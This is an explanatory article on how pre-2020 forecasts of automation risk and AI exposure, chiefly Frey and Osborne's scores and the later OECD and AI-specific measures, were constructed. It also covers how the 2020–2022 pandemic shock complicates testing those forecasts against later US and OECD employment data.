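# How the pandemic disrupted pre-2020 forecasts of automation and occupational exposure

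## What the forecasts measured and what the pandemic changed

Forecasts of automation estimate how much paid work machines could take over and which occupations would lose it first. Economists and consultancies published many of them between 2013 and 2019. The best known, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne 2013), from the University of Oxford, gave 702 US occupations a probability of computerisation and concluded that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk. Later estimates varied widely. *Robots, Automation, and Employment* (Wolters 2020), a review written at MIT, found studies that put between 10 million and 800 million jobs worldwide at risk over the next decade or so. Newspapers mostly treated such figures as forecasts of job loss.

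In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic removed about one US job in seven within two months, for reasons that had little to do with automation. Demand, wages, labour supply and where people worked all shifted over the next two years, so employment data since 2020 reflect both the pandemic and any effects of automation. Generative AI, software that writes text or code on request, arrived before these effects had subsided. Economists in 2026 still disagree about how much it contributed to the fall in young workers' employment in some office jobs.

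### Tasks and exposure

Nearly every estimate in this field treats an occupation as a set of tasks, some of which a machine might do. For the United States, the tasks come from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database covering more than 900 occupations. The department surveys workers in each occupation, consults experts for some occupations, and updates the database every year. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, counted 19,281 tasks in it.

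For example, O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives. The representatives give information and take orders by telephone or in person, keep records of each contact, work out charges, refer unresolved grievances to other departments, and check disputed merchandise against invoices. A chatbot can plausibly keep the records, but it cannot exchange a faulty kettle over a shop counter.

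Occupational exposure is the extent to which a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Researchers compute it by rating the tasks and adding up the ratings. Dominski and colleagues split each O\*NET task into about five subtasks, because a single task can mix different kinds of work, and estimate how much time each subtask takes. One of their three ratings is the share of that time AI could save. As an invented example, suppose a representative spends 60 percent of the day answering questions, where AI could save half the time; 25 percent keeping records, where it could save four fifths; and 15 percent on disputed bills, where it could save one fifth. The exposure on this rating is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 53 percent of the working day.

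Tasks often depend on one another, which the sum does not account for. A representative may need to hear a complaint directly from the customer to settle it, so handing the first conversation to a machine can make settling the complaint harder.

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own exposure ranking, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five sources. Three rate what AI could do in principle, and two match records of the use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to occupational tasks. BLS converts each source to a percentile rank and sorts the occupations into four groups, from low to very high. The ranking is relative, so it shows that a "very high" occupation is more exposed than others but not by how much. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, 206 occupations are in the top group, including customer service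 representatives and web developers.

### Adoption, risk scores and projections

Adoption, the use of a technology by firms or workers, can lag far behind exposure. Between November 2023 and January 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support. The University of Chicago's business school reported that only half had tried ChatGPT, and that women were 20 percentage points less likely to have used it than men in the same fields.

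An automation risk score is an estimated probability that an occupation could be automated. Frey and Osborne gave customer service representatives 0.55. They counted only occupations above 0.7 as high-risk, so these jobs are not among the 47 percent they put in that category. A score of 0.55 does not mean that 55 percent of the jobs will disappear. The score has no firm date, since Frey and Osborne gave the time frame as "perhaps a decade or two". Wolters stressed that it also rests on experts' answers to a hypothetical question about whether machines could do the job if large amounts of data about it were available.

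Each year, BLS projects employment over the next ten years from stated assumptions about the economy. *Customer Service Representatives*, its occupational profile from August 2025, projects a 5 percent decline, from 2.81 million jobs in 2024 to 2.66 million in 2034, as self-service systems and mobile apps take over simple requests. The following year's projections again show a 5 percent decline for these workers, and growth of nearly 4 percent for web developers, who are in the same top exposure group.

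BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment in the final year, does not try to anticipate recessions or booms, and assumes that technology advances at about its historical pace. If AI raised productivity equally fast in every industry, BLS's method would project higher output but the same employment. BLS could model uneven gains, but it has no data from which to estimate them. BLS's factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* defends the historical assumption by arguing that employers take time to work new technology into their business, but concedes that AI may break the pattern.

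The number of customer service representatives fell faster than either edition implied. The Daily Herald, citing a separate BLS survey, reported a drop of 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. That is more than four fifths of the loss BLS had projected for a decade. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different series, and it does not show what caused the fall. Chatbots could explain it, and so could firms cutting staff they had hired in a boom.

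### The shock, 2020 to 2022

US payroll employment fell to 85.6 percent of its February level by April 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It recovered to 94.9 percent a year later and reached 100.0 percent in July 2022. The losses and recoveries varied widely by industry.

| Employment as a percentage of February 2020 | April 2020 | April 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payroll jobs | 85.6 | 94.9 | 100.7 |
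| Accommodation and food services | 52.3 | 81.1 | 94.3 |
| Retail trade | 85.6 | 98.3 | 101.1 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 91.3 | 103.5 | 112.0 |
| Information | 91.0 | 96.0 | 105.6 |
| Professional and business services | 89.2 | 97.9 | 105.0 |
| Financial activities | 96.8 | 98.6 | 101.4 |

Without the pandemic, employment would probably have kept growing during the 29 months it took to return to its February 2020 level. When it regained that level, it was therefore probably still below the path it would have followed. Economists call that unobserved path the counterfactual, which is what employment would have been without the shock or technology under study.

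Working from home jumped at the same time. In May 2020, about 35 percent of employed people told the government's household survey that they had teleworked because of the pandemic. By June 2022 the figure was 7.1 percent, according to the HR Policy Association (2022), a body for human-resources executives. The decline greatly overstates the return to the office, since the question covered only telework attributed to the pandemic. Workers whose employers had made remote work permanent could drop out of the count without returning to the office.

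Employers then scrambled for workers. Payroll employment grew 4.7 percent between January 2021 and January 2022. Over the same period, employment in professional and business services, a sector full of desk jobs, rose from 97.2 percent to 102.4 percent of its February 2020 level. Workers took the opportunity to change jobs, and about 3 percent of employees quit each month in the last months of 2021, compared with 2.3 percent in February 2020.

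Inflation rose too, and the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates on 16 March 2022. By early November it had raised its target range from 0–0.25 percent to 3.75–4 percent, part of what Dominski and colleagues describe as the sharpest rise in decades. Higher rates discourage firms from investing and hiring, especially firms that expanded when borrowing was cheap. The technology sector, which had grown quickly during the pandemic, began to contract in late 2022.

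OpenAI released ChatGPT that same November. BLS (2025) notes that AI has been in the news constantly since then, though its use at work took longer to spread. Dominski and colleagues date that spread from March 2023. Either date makes an awkward base period for measuring changes in employment, because technology firms were coming down from a hiring peak and interest rates were still climbing.

### Why a forecast can miss

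The technology may develop differently from what the forecaster expected. Several things must also happen before a laboratory demonstration leads to a lost job. Wolters lists the steps that the consultancy McKinsey used in its 2017 forecast: machines must match every capability an activity requires, someone must build a marketable product, the product must cost less than the worker, and firms must then adopt it. A delay at any step makes the forecast's timing wrong. Even complete adoption need not shrink an occupation, because lower production costs can raise demand enough to preserve jobs. Wolters calls this the productivity effect and distinguishes it from the displacement effect, in which machines replace workers.

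Employment can also change for reasons unrelated to the technology, which may make a good forecast look bad or a bad one look good. Slides by Osborne give waiters and waitresses a score of 0.94. By April 2020, nearly half the jobs in accommodation and food services were gone, which would have seemed to confirm the score, but the cause was an epidemic that had shut dining rooms. Drivers of industrial trucks, such as forklifts, also scored above 0.9. Yet transportation and warehousing, which employs many of them, had 12 percent more jobs in November 2022 than before the pandemic, as shoppers bought more online. Warehouses could have automated a fair amount of work in those years without any visible effect on the industry's total employment.

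### Difference-in-differences and placebo tests

Since nobody can observe the counterfactual, economists estimate it by comparing groups. The commonest method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a more affected group and subtracts the change in a less affected group over the same period:

effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (less exposed group after − less exposed group before)

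The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the technology.

The pandemic broke that condition badly, as a crude calculation from the payroll table shows. The calculation uses information, an industry of publishers, broadcasters and software firms, to represent the exposed group, and accommodation and food services to represent the less exposed one. From February 2020 to November 2022, employment rose 5.6 points in information and fell 5.7 points in accommodation and food, putting the exposed industry 11.3 points ahead. From April 2020 to November 2022, it rose 14.6 points in information and 42.0 points in accommodation and food, putting the exposed industry 27.4 points behind. Changing only the base month reverses the result. ChatGPT can't explain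 either result, because OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022.

Serious studies choose their comparisons more carefully. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers whose employers had different chatbot policies, so a shock to a whole occupation would affect both sides of the comparison. They found no significant effect from chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied.

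Dominski and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2026 the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation by which an occupation's exposure had risen. As a placebo test, they ran the same regressions on 2017 to 2022, before generative AI could have mattered. A similar pattern in those years would have pointed to another cause, but they found none. This is good evidence against a decline that was already under way before the pandemic, but weaker evidence against forces that built up alongside ChatGPT, such as high interest rates and the contraction in technology, because most of their effect would fall outside the placebo years. Dominski and colleagues test some of these rival causes separately but do not claim that their estimates identify the causal effect of AI.

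## How the pre-2020 forecasts were made

The best-known forecasts from before 2020 rest on 70 yes-or-no judgements, each about whether machines could do a particular job. Frey and Osborne made these judgements in 2013 with a group of machine-learning researchers. Economists at the OECD later reused them but estimated that far fewer jobs were at risk. Other researchers used different data to score occupations' exposure specifically to AI, and different occupations scored highest.

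### The theory behind the 47 percent

Frey and Osborne started from a 2003 argument by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in the rest. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had made that division out of date, because software could now find patterns in data without a programmer writing the rules. They argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task unless it involved one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

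They expressed this as a production function:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Q is output, L_S is labour in tasks that machines can take over, C is computer capital, and L_NS is labour in bottleneck tasks. β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output depends on bottleneck work. L_S and C are added together, so one unit of computer capital can replace exactly one unit of susceptible labour. The theory predicts that as computing gets cheaper, workers move from the susceptible tasks to the bottleneck ones. It does not cover unemployment. Frey and Osborne calculated the 47 percent in a separate statistical exercise, without using this theory.

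### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne and the machine-learning researchers read O\*NET's job descriptions and task lists. For each occupation, they asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, "conditional on the availability of big data". They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, allowing for some simplification of the work, and 0 otherwise. They labelled only the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave a 1 to 37 of these, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and a 0 to the rest, including physicians, clergy and fashion designers.

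To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O\*NET ratings to stand for the bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

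O\*NET anchors most of these ratings with examples. For manual dexterity, the low example is screwing in a light bulb, the middle one is packing oranges into crates as fast as possible, and the high one is open-heart surgery.

They then trained a classifier, a program that works from sorted examples to estimate how likely a new item is to belong to a category. It computes a hidden number f from an occupation's nine ratings and converts it into a probability:

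P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 3.5 gives 0.97, and an f of −3.1 gives 0.04. In logistic regression, f is a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne preferred a Gaussian process, which assumes only that f varies smoothly. Occupations with similar ratings therefore get similar scores, and an occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a probability closer to 0.5. A Gaussian process also lets the ratings interact, so one might matter only when another is high.

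The researchers tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times. They measured the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen "automatable" occupation above a randomly chosen "not automatable" one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The Gaussian process scored 0.894 and logistic regression 0.827. The classifier could therefore reproduce the researchers' judgements fairly well from the nine ratings, but the test can't show whether those judgements were right, because it compares the predictions only with the researchers' own labels.

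Some of the final scores contradict the labels, because Frey and Osborne treated each label as possibly wrong and let an occupation's ratings outweigh it. The researchers had labelled waiters and waitresses as not automatable, but the occupation scored 0.94, so the 47 percent includes every waiter and waitress in the country. Surveyors were labelled automatable but scored 0.38.

In the last step, Frey and Osborne matched the 702 scores to 2010 employment data for 138 million jobs. They called scores above 0.7 high risk and scores below 0.3 low risk, which put 47 percent of employment at high risk, 19 percent at medium and 33 percent at low. These cutoffs place all aircraft mechanics, at 0.71, in the high-risk group and all hotel and household cleaners, at 0.69, in the medium group.

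### What Frey and Osborne claimed about jobs

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They considered only jobs that existed in 2010 and only the replacement of workers, not any jobs that technology might create. They also set no firm date for automation.

Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" also suggested reading its probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations automated "relatively soon". It described two waves of automation, separated by a plateau while engineers worked on the bottlenecks. The first wave would replace most transport and logistics workers, the bulk of office support staff and much of factory labour. Newspapers that presented the scores as a forecast of job loss ignored the paper's disclaimer that it was not making one, but the timeline was in the paper.

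The two waves may be a by-product of the method. The scores cluster near 0 and 1 with few in between, which Frey and Osborne took as a sign of a plateau between the waves. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) think it much more likely that the pattern comes from training a logistic model on labels split almost evenly between yes and no.

### Objections to the labels and the cut-off

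Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, doubt that the labellers knew the jobs well. The labellers gave accountants and auditors a 1 (automatable), although O\*NET's description of the occupation includes interpreting records to give advice, and some of its tasks involve interviewing staff.

The question's wording was also a problem because it assumed that big data was available and so ignored the work of gathering it, which is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland counted 13 non-routine cognitive occupations with a label of 1 and found that 12 of them rate average or higher on "getting information". Wolters gives the example of taxi drivers, whom software could perhaps replace if someone held vast records of roads, weather and driver behaviour, but the label doesn't account for whether anyone would collect those records.

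Wolters also finds some individual scores implausible. Airline pilots got 0.18 although autopilots already do most of the flying, while industrial truck operators got 0.93. Wolters compares flying with driving a truck, but industrial truck operators drive forklifts and similar vehicles around warehouses and factories, which Frey and Osborne considered easy places for robots to navigate. Commercial pilots are a stronger example from the same list, because their score of 0.55 is three times that of airline pilots.

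A more serious problem is that some of the bottleneck ratings rise with predicted risk. If dexterity holds back automation, high-risk jobs should need less of it, but in Frey and Osborne's own results manual dexterity averages 22 out of 100 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones. Coelli and Borland found the same pattern in all three ratings for perception and manipulation, probably because jobs with a lot of handwork tend to need little originality or persuasion. The risk scores mostly reflect how much creative and social skill a job takes, which helps explain why Frey and Osborne found that risk falls steeply with pay and education. They also gave no detailed reason for choosing these nine ratings from the 246 that O\*NET offers.

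The 0.7 cut-off is arbitrary, and the headline number depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of US employees above several cut-offs, first with Frey and Osborne's scores and then with scores from a plain logistic regression on the same 70 labels.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's scores | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% |
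| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% |

The figure at a cutoff of 0.7 is slightly above 47 percent because the data leave out the self-employed. A reader who wanted to be nearly certain before calling a job at risk could have used a cutoff of 0.95 and reported 17 percent.

### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne's method gives everyone in an occupation the same score. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, thought this overstated the risk, because automation usually takes over particular tasks, and people with the same job title do different tasks. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks individual workers what they do on the job.

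The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each American respondent could match several of Frey and Osborne's scores. Arntz and colleagues assigned each person all the possible scores, then ran a regression that predicted the score from the person's tasks and from traits such as education, income and firm size. They gave more weight to the possible scores closer to the prediction and reran the regression, repeating both steps until the weights stopped changing. The final prediction was that worker's risk score. For the other countries, they put workers' answers into the equation they had estimated on Americans.

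*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) used Frey and Osborne's 70 percent cut-off and found 9 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation. The average across 21 countries was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria and Germany. Earlier researchers had applied Frey and Osborne's scores directly to German occupations and found 59 percent of jobs at high risk.

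Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop to the tasks people do within high-risk occupations. Bookkeeping clerks have a score of 0.98, but only 24 percent of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespersons, who score 0.92, the share is 4 percent. When a regression accounts for these tasks, most such workers fall below 0.7.

Part of the drop is statistical, however. Suppose a broad group contains three equally large occupations with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. Frey and Osborne's headcount puts two thirds of the workers at high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish the occupations, and the workers' answers about tasks don't help, each worker's estimated risk is the average, 0.65, and nobody counts as high risk, though the average hasn't changed. Real answers carry some information, so the actual effect is milder, but any regression produces predictions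 less spread out than the scores it starts from. Because the cut-off for high risk is near the top of the scale, a narrower spread lowers the count. Coelli and Borland argue that this blurring, which comes from a survey with only 39 occupational groups and a limited list of tasks, explains the drop better than real differences between workers in the same occupation.

A later OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), used a finer classification of occupations and chose tasks closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. It used the Canadian part of the survey because that part codes occupations in more detail, as Quintini (2019) explained in a conference talk. According to the research summary site IZA World of Labor (2018), the study estimated that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries, held by about 66 million workers, had a probability of automation above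 70 percent. Another 32 percent of jobs fell between 50 and 70 percent, where Nedelkoska and Quintini expected large changes in the work. The estimated share of jobs above 70 percent was 10 percent in the United States, GeekWire reported, compared with 33 percent in Slovakia and 6 percent in Norway.

Finer occupational codes raised the US figure by only about one point, so coarse codes can't be the main reason for the gap between 47 and 9 percent. A narrower spread could still be the main reason, because the survey asks about far fewer tasks than O\*NET lists. Frey, in *Automation and the future of work*, a commentary for the Oxford Martin School, described the later studies as reaching very different conclusions, but they use the same judgements about what machines can do. Wolters points out that all these figures depend on the same 70 labels, so if the labellers were wrong about accountants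 or cashiers, the mistake also affects the 9 and 14 percent figures.

### Scores built for AI

Frey and Osborne considered robots, software and machine learning together. Between 2018 and early 2020, three groups of researchers built scores for AI alone. These scores measure exposure, meaning how far AI bears on an occupation's work, rather than the risk that machines could do all of it.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans measured how heavily an occupation relies on the abilities in which AI has progressed most, according to Georgieff and Hyee's *Artificial intelligence and employment* (2021). The calculation is essentially a weighted average. In an invented example with two abilities, AI's progress rates 0.9 in understanding text and 0.1 in manual dexterity. A job that is 90 percent text and 10 percent handwork scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. A job that is 40 percent text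 and 60 percent handwork scores 0.42.

Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with the wording of job tasks. An occupation scores high if inventors have patented AI for the things its workers do, such as predicting the course of a disease or detecting fraud. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had people rate how suitable work tasks were for machine learning, using a checklist of criteria such as clear inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples and quick feedback. Tasks that required long chains of reasoning or physical skill scored lower. The researchers found some suitable tasks in most occupations, but few occupations in which machine learning could do every task.

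Felten, Raj and Seamans's method produces a ranking very different from Frey and Osborne's. Georgieff and Hyee extended it to 23 countries and found the highest exposure in white-collar occupations with highly educated workers. Cleaners in the country where they were most exposed had only half the exposure of business professionals in the country where they were least exposed. In Frey and Osborne's list, most managers and professionals score near zero. The rankings differ because AI had advanced most in the abilities that non-routine mental work requires, while Frey and Osborne's ratings counted originality and social skill as protection against automation.

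Both rankings can be right, since a job can use AI heavily and still need people. Georgieff and Hyee noted in 2021 that the most exposed workers also relied more than others on abilities AI then lacked, such as inductive reasoning and social intelligence. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, a later OECD study, similarly found that machines could now replicate several advanced cognitive skills, but that highly skilled occupations remained less at risk because they also required skills machines lacked.

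### Three occupations on each scale

The ratings for cashiers, customer service representatives and software developers depend heavily on the scale used. Frey and Osborne published exact scores for all three. The last column gives rough placements based on how Felten, Raj and Seamans's method works.

| Occupation | Label | Frey and Osborne's score | Risk group | AI exposure by abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
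| Cashiers | 1 | 0.97 | High | Low to middle |
| Customer service representatives | None | 0.55 | Medium | Fairly high |
| Software developers, applications | None | 0.042 | Low | High |
| Software developers, systems software | None | 0.13 | Low | High |

Frey and Osborne rated cashiers the most replaceable of the three occupations, writing that self-service technology had already largely taken over the work. The OECD survey places cashiers in a broad group of sales workers whose scores range from 0.28 for supervisors of shop staff to 0.99 for telemarketers. Arntz and colleagues found that selling and working with the hands raise a worker's predicted risk and that cooperating with colleagues lowers it, so two cashiers in the same shop could have predicted risks on either side of 0.7. On the machine-learning checklist, cashiers' short, fully recorded transactions favour automation, but handling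 goods counts against it.

Frey and Osborne gave customer service representatives a middling risk of automation. The job would probably fall into Nedelkoska and Quintini's band of 50 to 70 percent, because exchanging information raises the predicted risk and persuading people lowers it. It should score higher on the AI scales, since most of the work is language and call centres hold large records of past conversations.

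Software developers have some of the lowest scores in Frey and Osborne's list because the occupation rates high for originality. Computer programmers, whom O\*NET lists separately, scored 0.48. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that "even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable", and that large databases of code might let algorithms learn to write programs from a human's specification. Their method could not account for that possibility. The ability scale puts developers near the top. The machine-learning checklist is less clear-cut for them, because tasks that require long chains of reasoning score lower on it. Webb's patents are the least useful for any of the three jobs, because his examples of AI, such as medical prognosis and fraud detection, belong to other professions.

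### What the methods left out

McKinsey's 2017 forecast modelled costs and adoption, but none of these scores includes prices. Frey and Osborne acknowledged this omission and noted that eighteenth-century cotton producers at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were much higher relative to the cost of machines than elsewhere. They also left out laws and public resistance. When they wrote, California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars, and the British government had scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it.

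The scores also leave out the productivity effect. Georgieff and Hyee cite weaving, in which nineteenth-century machines took over 98 percent of the tasks. Cloth became cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the number of weavers grew. A score for weavers in 1800 could have been accurate about the tasks and still have wrongly suggested that jobs would decline.

The scores also leave out labour supply. Frey and Osborne did not account for future wages or labour shortages, beyond expecting wages to rise relative to the price of machines in the long run. None of the scores allows for an outside shock such as the pandemic. Frey and Osborne's score for cashiers was 0.97 throughout, although a restaurant owner who couldn't fill shifts in 2021 had more reason to buy an ordering kiosk than in 2013, and an owner whose dining room was shut in April 2020 had no use for it.

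## Forecasts compared with employment before and after 2020

By 2019 the early scores were old enough to compare with what had happened to jobs. Frey and Osborne had set out to show what machines could do, and many other things affect employment, so a fair test is only whether high-scoring occupations fared worse than low-scoring ones. In all three comparisons that use pre-pandemic data, the high-scoring occupations did not shrink as a group.

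### Tests that end before the pandemic

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with employment changes in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest. If the high-risk label were unrelated to growth, a gap that large would occur about 15 percent of the time. The full scores predicted growth better than the label. An occupation with a score of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a score of 0, a difference that would rarely occur by chance, but the scores explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

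Coelli and Borland then tested the scores against the older idea of routine work, one of the frameworks Frey and Osborne had called inadequate. They grouped occupations by whether they were routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual. Routine cognitive jobs, which are mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. This grouping alone explained 8 percent of the variation. When they put the scores and the groups in the same regression, the gap linked to the scores shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The two measures overlap heavily, with 81 percent of routine cognitive employment in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, compared with 12 percent of non-routine cognitive employment.

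In Frey and Osborne's theory, handwork is a barrier to automation, but their risk scores rise with the amount of handwork in a job. The theory did better than the scores on physical work. Coelli and Borland found that the third of jobs needing the least perception and manipulation grew 6.3 points more slowly than the middle third, as the theory implies. The scores were far off for personal care aides, which Frey and Osborne had put in the high-risk group. That occupation grew from 1.14 million workers to more than 2 million in five years.

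In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) ran a similar test on 21 OECD countries from 2012 to 2019, using the OECD's risk scores. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. An OECD policy brief (2021) with the same title gives more detail. For every 10 points of extra risk, average job tenure also fell by about a month over the seven years.

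These growth rates are plain averages across 38 broad occupations, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. Average growth was 12 percent, but 8.4 percent when occupations were weighted by size. The starting year also affects the growth rates, because 2012 came soon after the financial crisis, and employment grew fastest afterwards in the countries that had lost the most jobs. Employment did not grow more slowly in countries with higher average risk. The OECD suggests that automation raised productivity, lowered prices and so increased demand. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk of all 38 occupations and the second-fastest growth.

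The third comparison tests official projections. In a 2022 BLS article, Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that four widely cited works on automation had used as examples of threatened jobs. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than all US jobs and close to the 7.8 percent that BLS had projected. The projections for individual occupations were often far off.

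| Occupation | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Labourers and freight, stock and material movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| All 27 occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The group's overall growth was close to the projection because the errors cancelled out. Ten of the occupations were threatened only by new robots and AI, and they grew by 13.9 percent against a projected 8.7 percent. The other 17 had already been affected by earlier kinds of computing, and they grew by 2.7 percent against a projected 7.1 percent.

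Some of the large misses had little to do with automation. BLS researchers attributed most of the fall in telemarketing to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and most of the expected fall in programming to offshoring. Handel thinks online shopping may explain the growth in freight and stock handling. Telemarketing looks like Frey and Osborne's best prediction because they gave it a score of 0.99, but it declined in those years mainly because people stopped answering the phone.

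An occupation that shrinks by a quarter each decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in twenty years. Handel also found that only 15 percent of occupations, holding 9 percent of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. Handel treated Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure as a forecast of jobs lost over 20 years, although they had said it was not one.

### The Chicago Fed study of 2019 to 2024

*Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), extended the comparison through the pandemic. It started from Frey and Osborne's scores and the AI applicability scores that Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues derived from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. An occupation has a high AI applicability score when people successfully use the chatbot for a large share of the occupation's work. Tomlinson and colleagues listed the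 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest.

Broady and colleagues found Frey and Osborne scores for 70 of those 80 occupations and looked up the occupations' employment and pay in BLS's annual survey of employers. They started with the 2019 data because BLS changed its occupational codes after 2018.

| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment, 2019–24 | Average change in pay, 2019–24 |
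|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 and above) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The moderate-risk group did worse than the high-risk group, the opposite of what the risk scores would predict. Outcomes also varied widely within each group. In the high-risk group, employment fell 51 percent for telemarketers and rose 131 percent for models. Broady and colleagues concluded that the scores are better read as signs of which occupations will change than as forecasts of job loss. They do not claim that automation or AI caused these changes in employment.

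### How fragile the averages are

Each average gives every occupation the same weight. In the moderate group, customer service representatives, with nearly 3 million workers, count as much as embalmers or motorboat operators. Each group has so few occupations that one outlier can move the average by several points, as recalculations from the published list show.

| Calculation | High risk | Moderate risk | Low risk |
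|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −3% | −6% | +8% |
| Leaving out models | −6% | −6% | +8% |
| High risk starting at 0.65 instead of 0.70 | −6% | +2% | +8% |
| Median occupation instead of the average | −3.5% | −7.5% | +0.5% |
| Broady's later list of 73 occupations | −3% | −6% | +2% |

Leaving out models, a small occupation, doubles the decline in the high-risk group, and the moderate-risk group no longer does worse. Lowering the cut-off for high risk has an even larger effect. Five occupations score between 0.66 and 0.69, including production workers' helpers, whose employment fell 45 percent, and statistical assistants, whose employment fell 40 percent. With those five in the high-risk group, employment growth falls consistently as risk rises, so how accurate the scores look depends on the cut-off.

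The last row comes from slides in which Broady added three occupations to the low-risk group. Two of them show large falls, 78.7 percent for "Surgical Assistants/Physician Assistants" and 41.7 percent for database administrators and architects. Both are probably matching errors. BLS used a mix of old and new occupational codes in 2019 and 2020, including some combinations that exist in neither system, so an occupation can appear to shrink sharply when BLS has only split it in two. Without those two, the low-risk average would be about 9 percent.

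The low-risk group did best in all five versions. Its lead ranges from about 4 to 14 points, and the order of the other two groups depends on the calculation.

### Choosing the starting year

Broady and colleagues also added up employment in the occupations with the highest and lowest AI applicability. These totals count every worker once, so small occupations don't skew them. From 2019 to 2024, employment in the high-applicability occupations grew by about 4 percent, from nearly 8.3 million to 8.62 million. In the low-applicability occupations, such as roofers and dishwashers, it fell by about 1 percent, from 3.97 million to 3.91 million. Broady and colleagues suggest that generative AI may have helped workers in exposed jobs more than it replaced them.

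The comparison comes out differently with a later starting year.

| Starting year | Change to 2024, highest AI applicability | Change to 2024, lowest AI applicability | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +4.1% | −1.3% | +5.4 |
| 2020 | +8.6% | +9.1% | −0.5 |
| 2021 | +7.5% | +10.0% | −2.5 |
| 2022 | +1.7% | +5.7% | −4.0 |

In the first year of the pandemic, low-applicability jobs lost 9.5 percent of their workers and high-applicability jobs lost 4.2 percent. A comparison that starts in 2019 includes that loss, while one that starts in 2020 counts the recovery as growth. Starting in 2019 could make AI appear to have helped exposed workers, and starting in 2022 could make it appear to have hurt them. ChatGPT was available for most of the period from 2022 to 2024, but for less than half of the period from 2019 to 2024.

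Both 2019 and 2022 have drawbacks as base years. Starting in 2019 compares two fairly normal years, but the result includes the advantage exposed jobs had during lockdowns because they were easier to do from home. A 2022 base leaves out the worst of the pandemic, but it falls at the height of the hiring boom, when some office employers had hired more people than they would keep.

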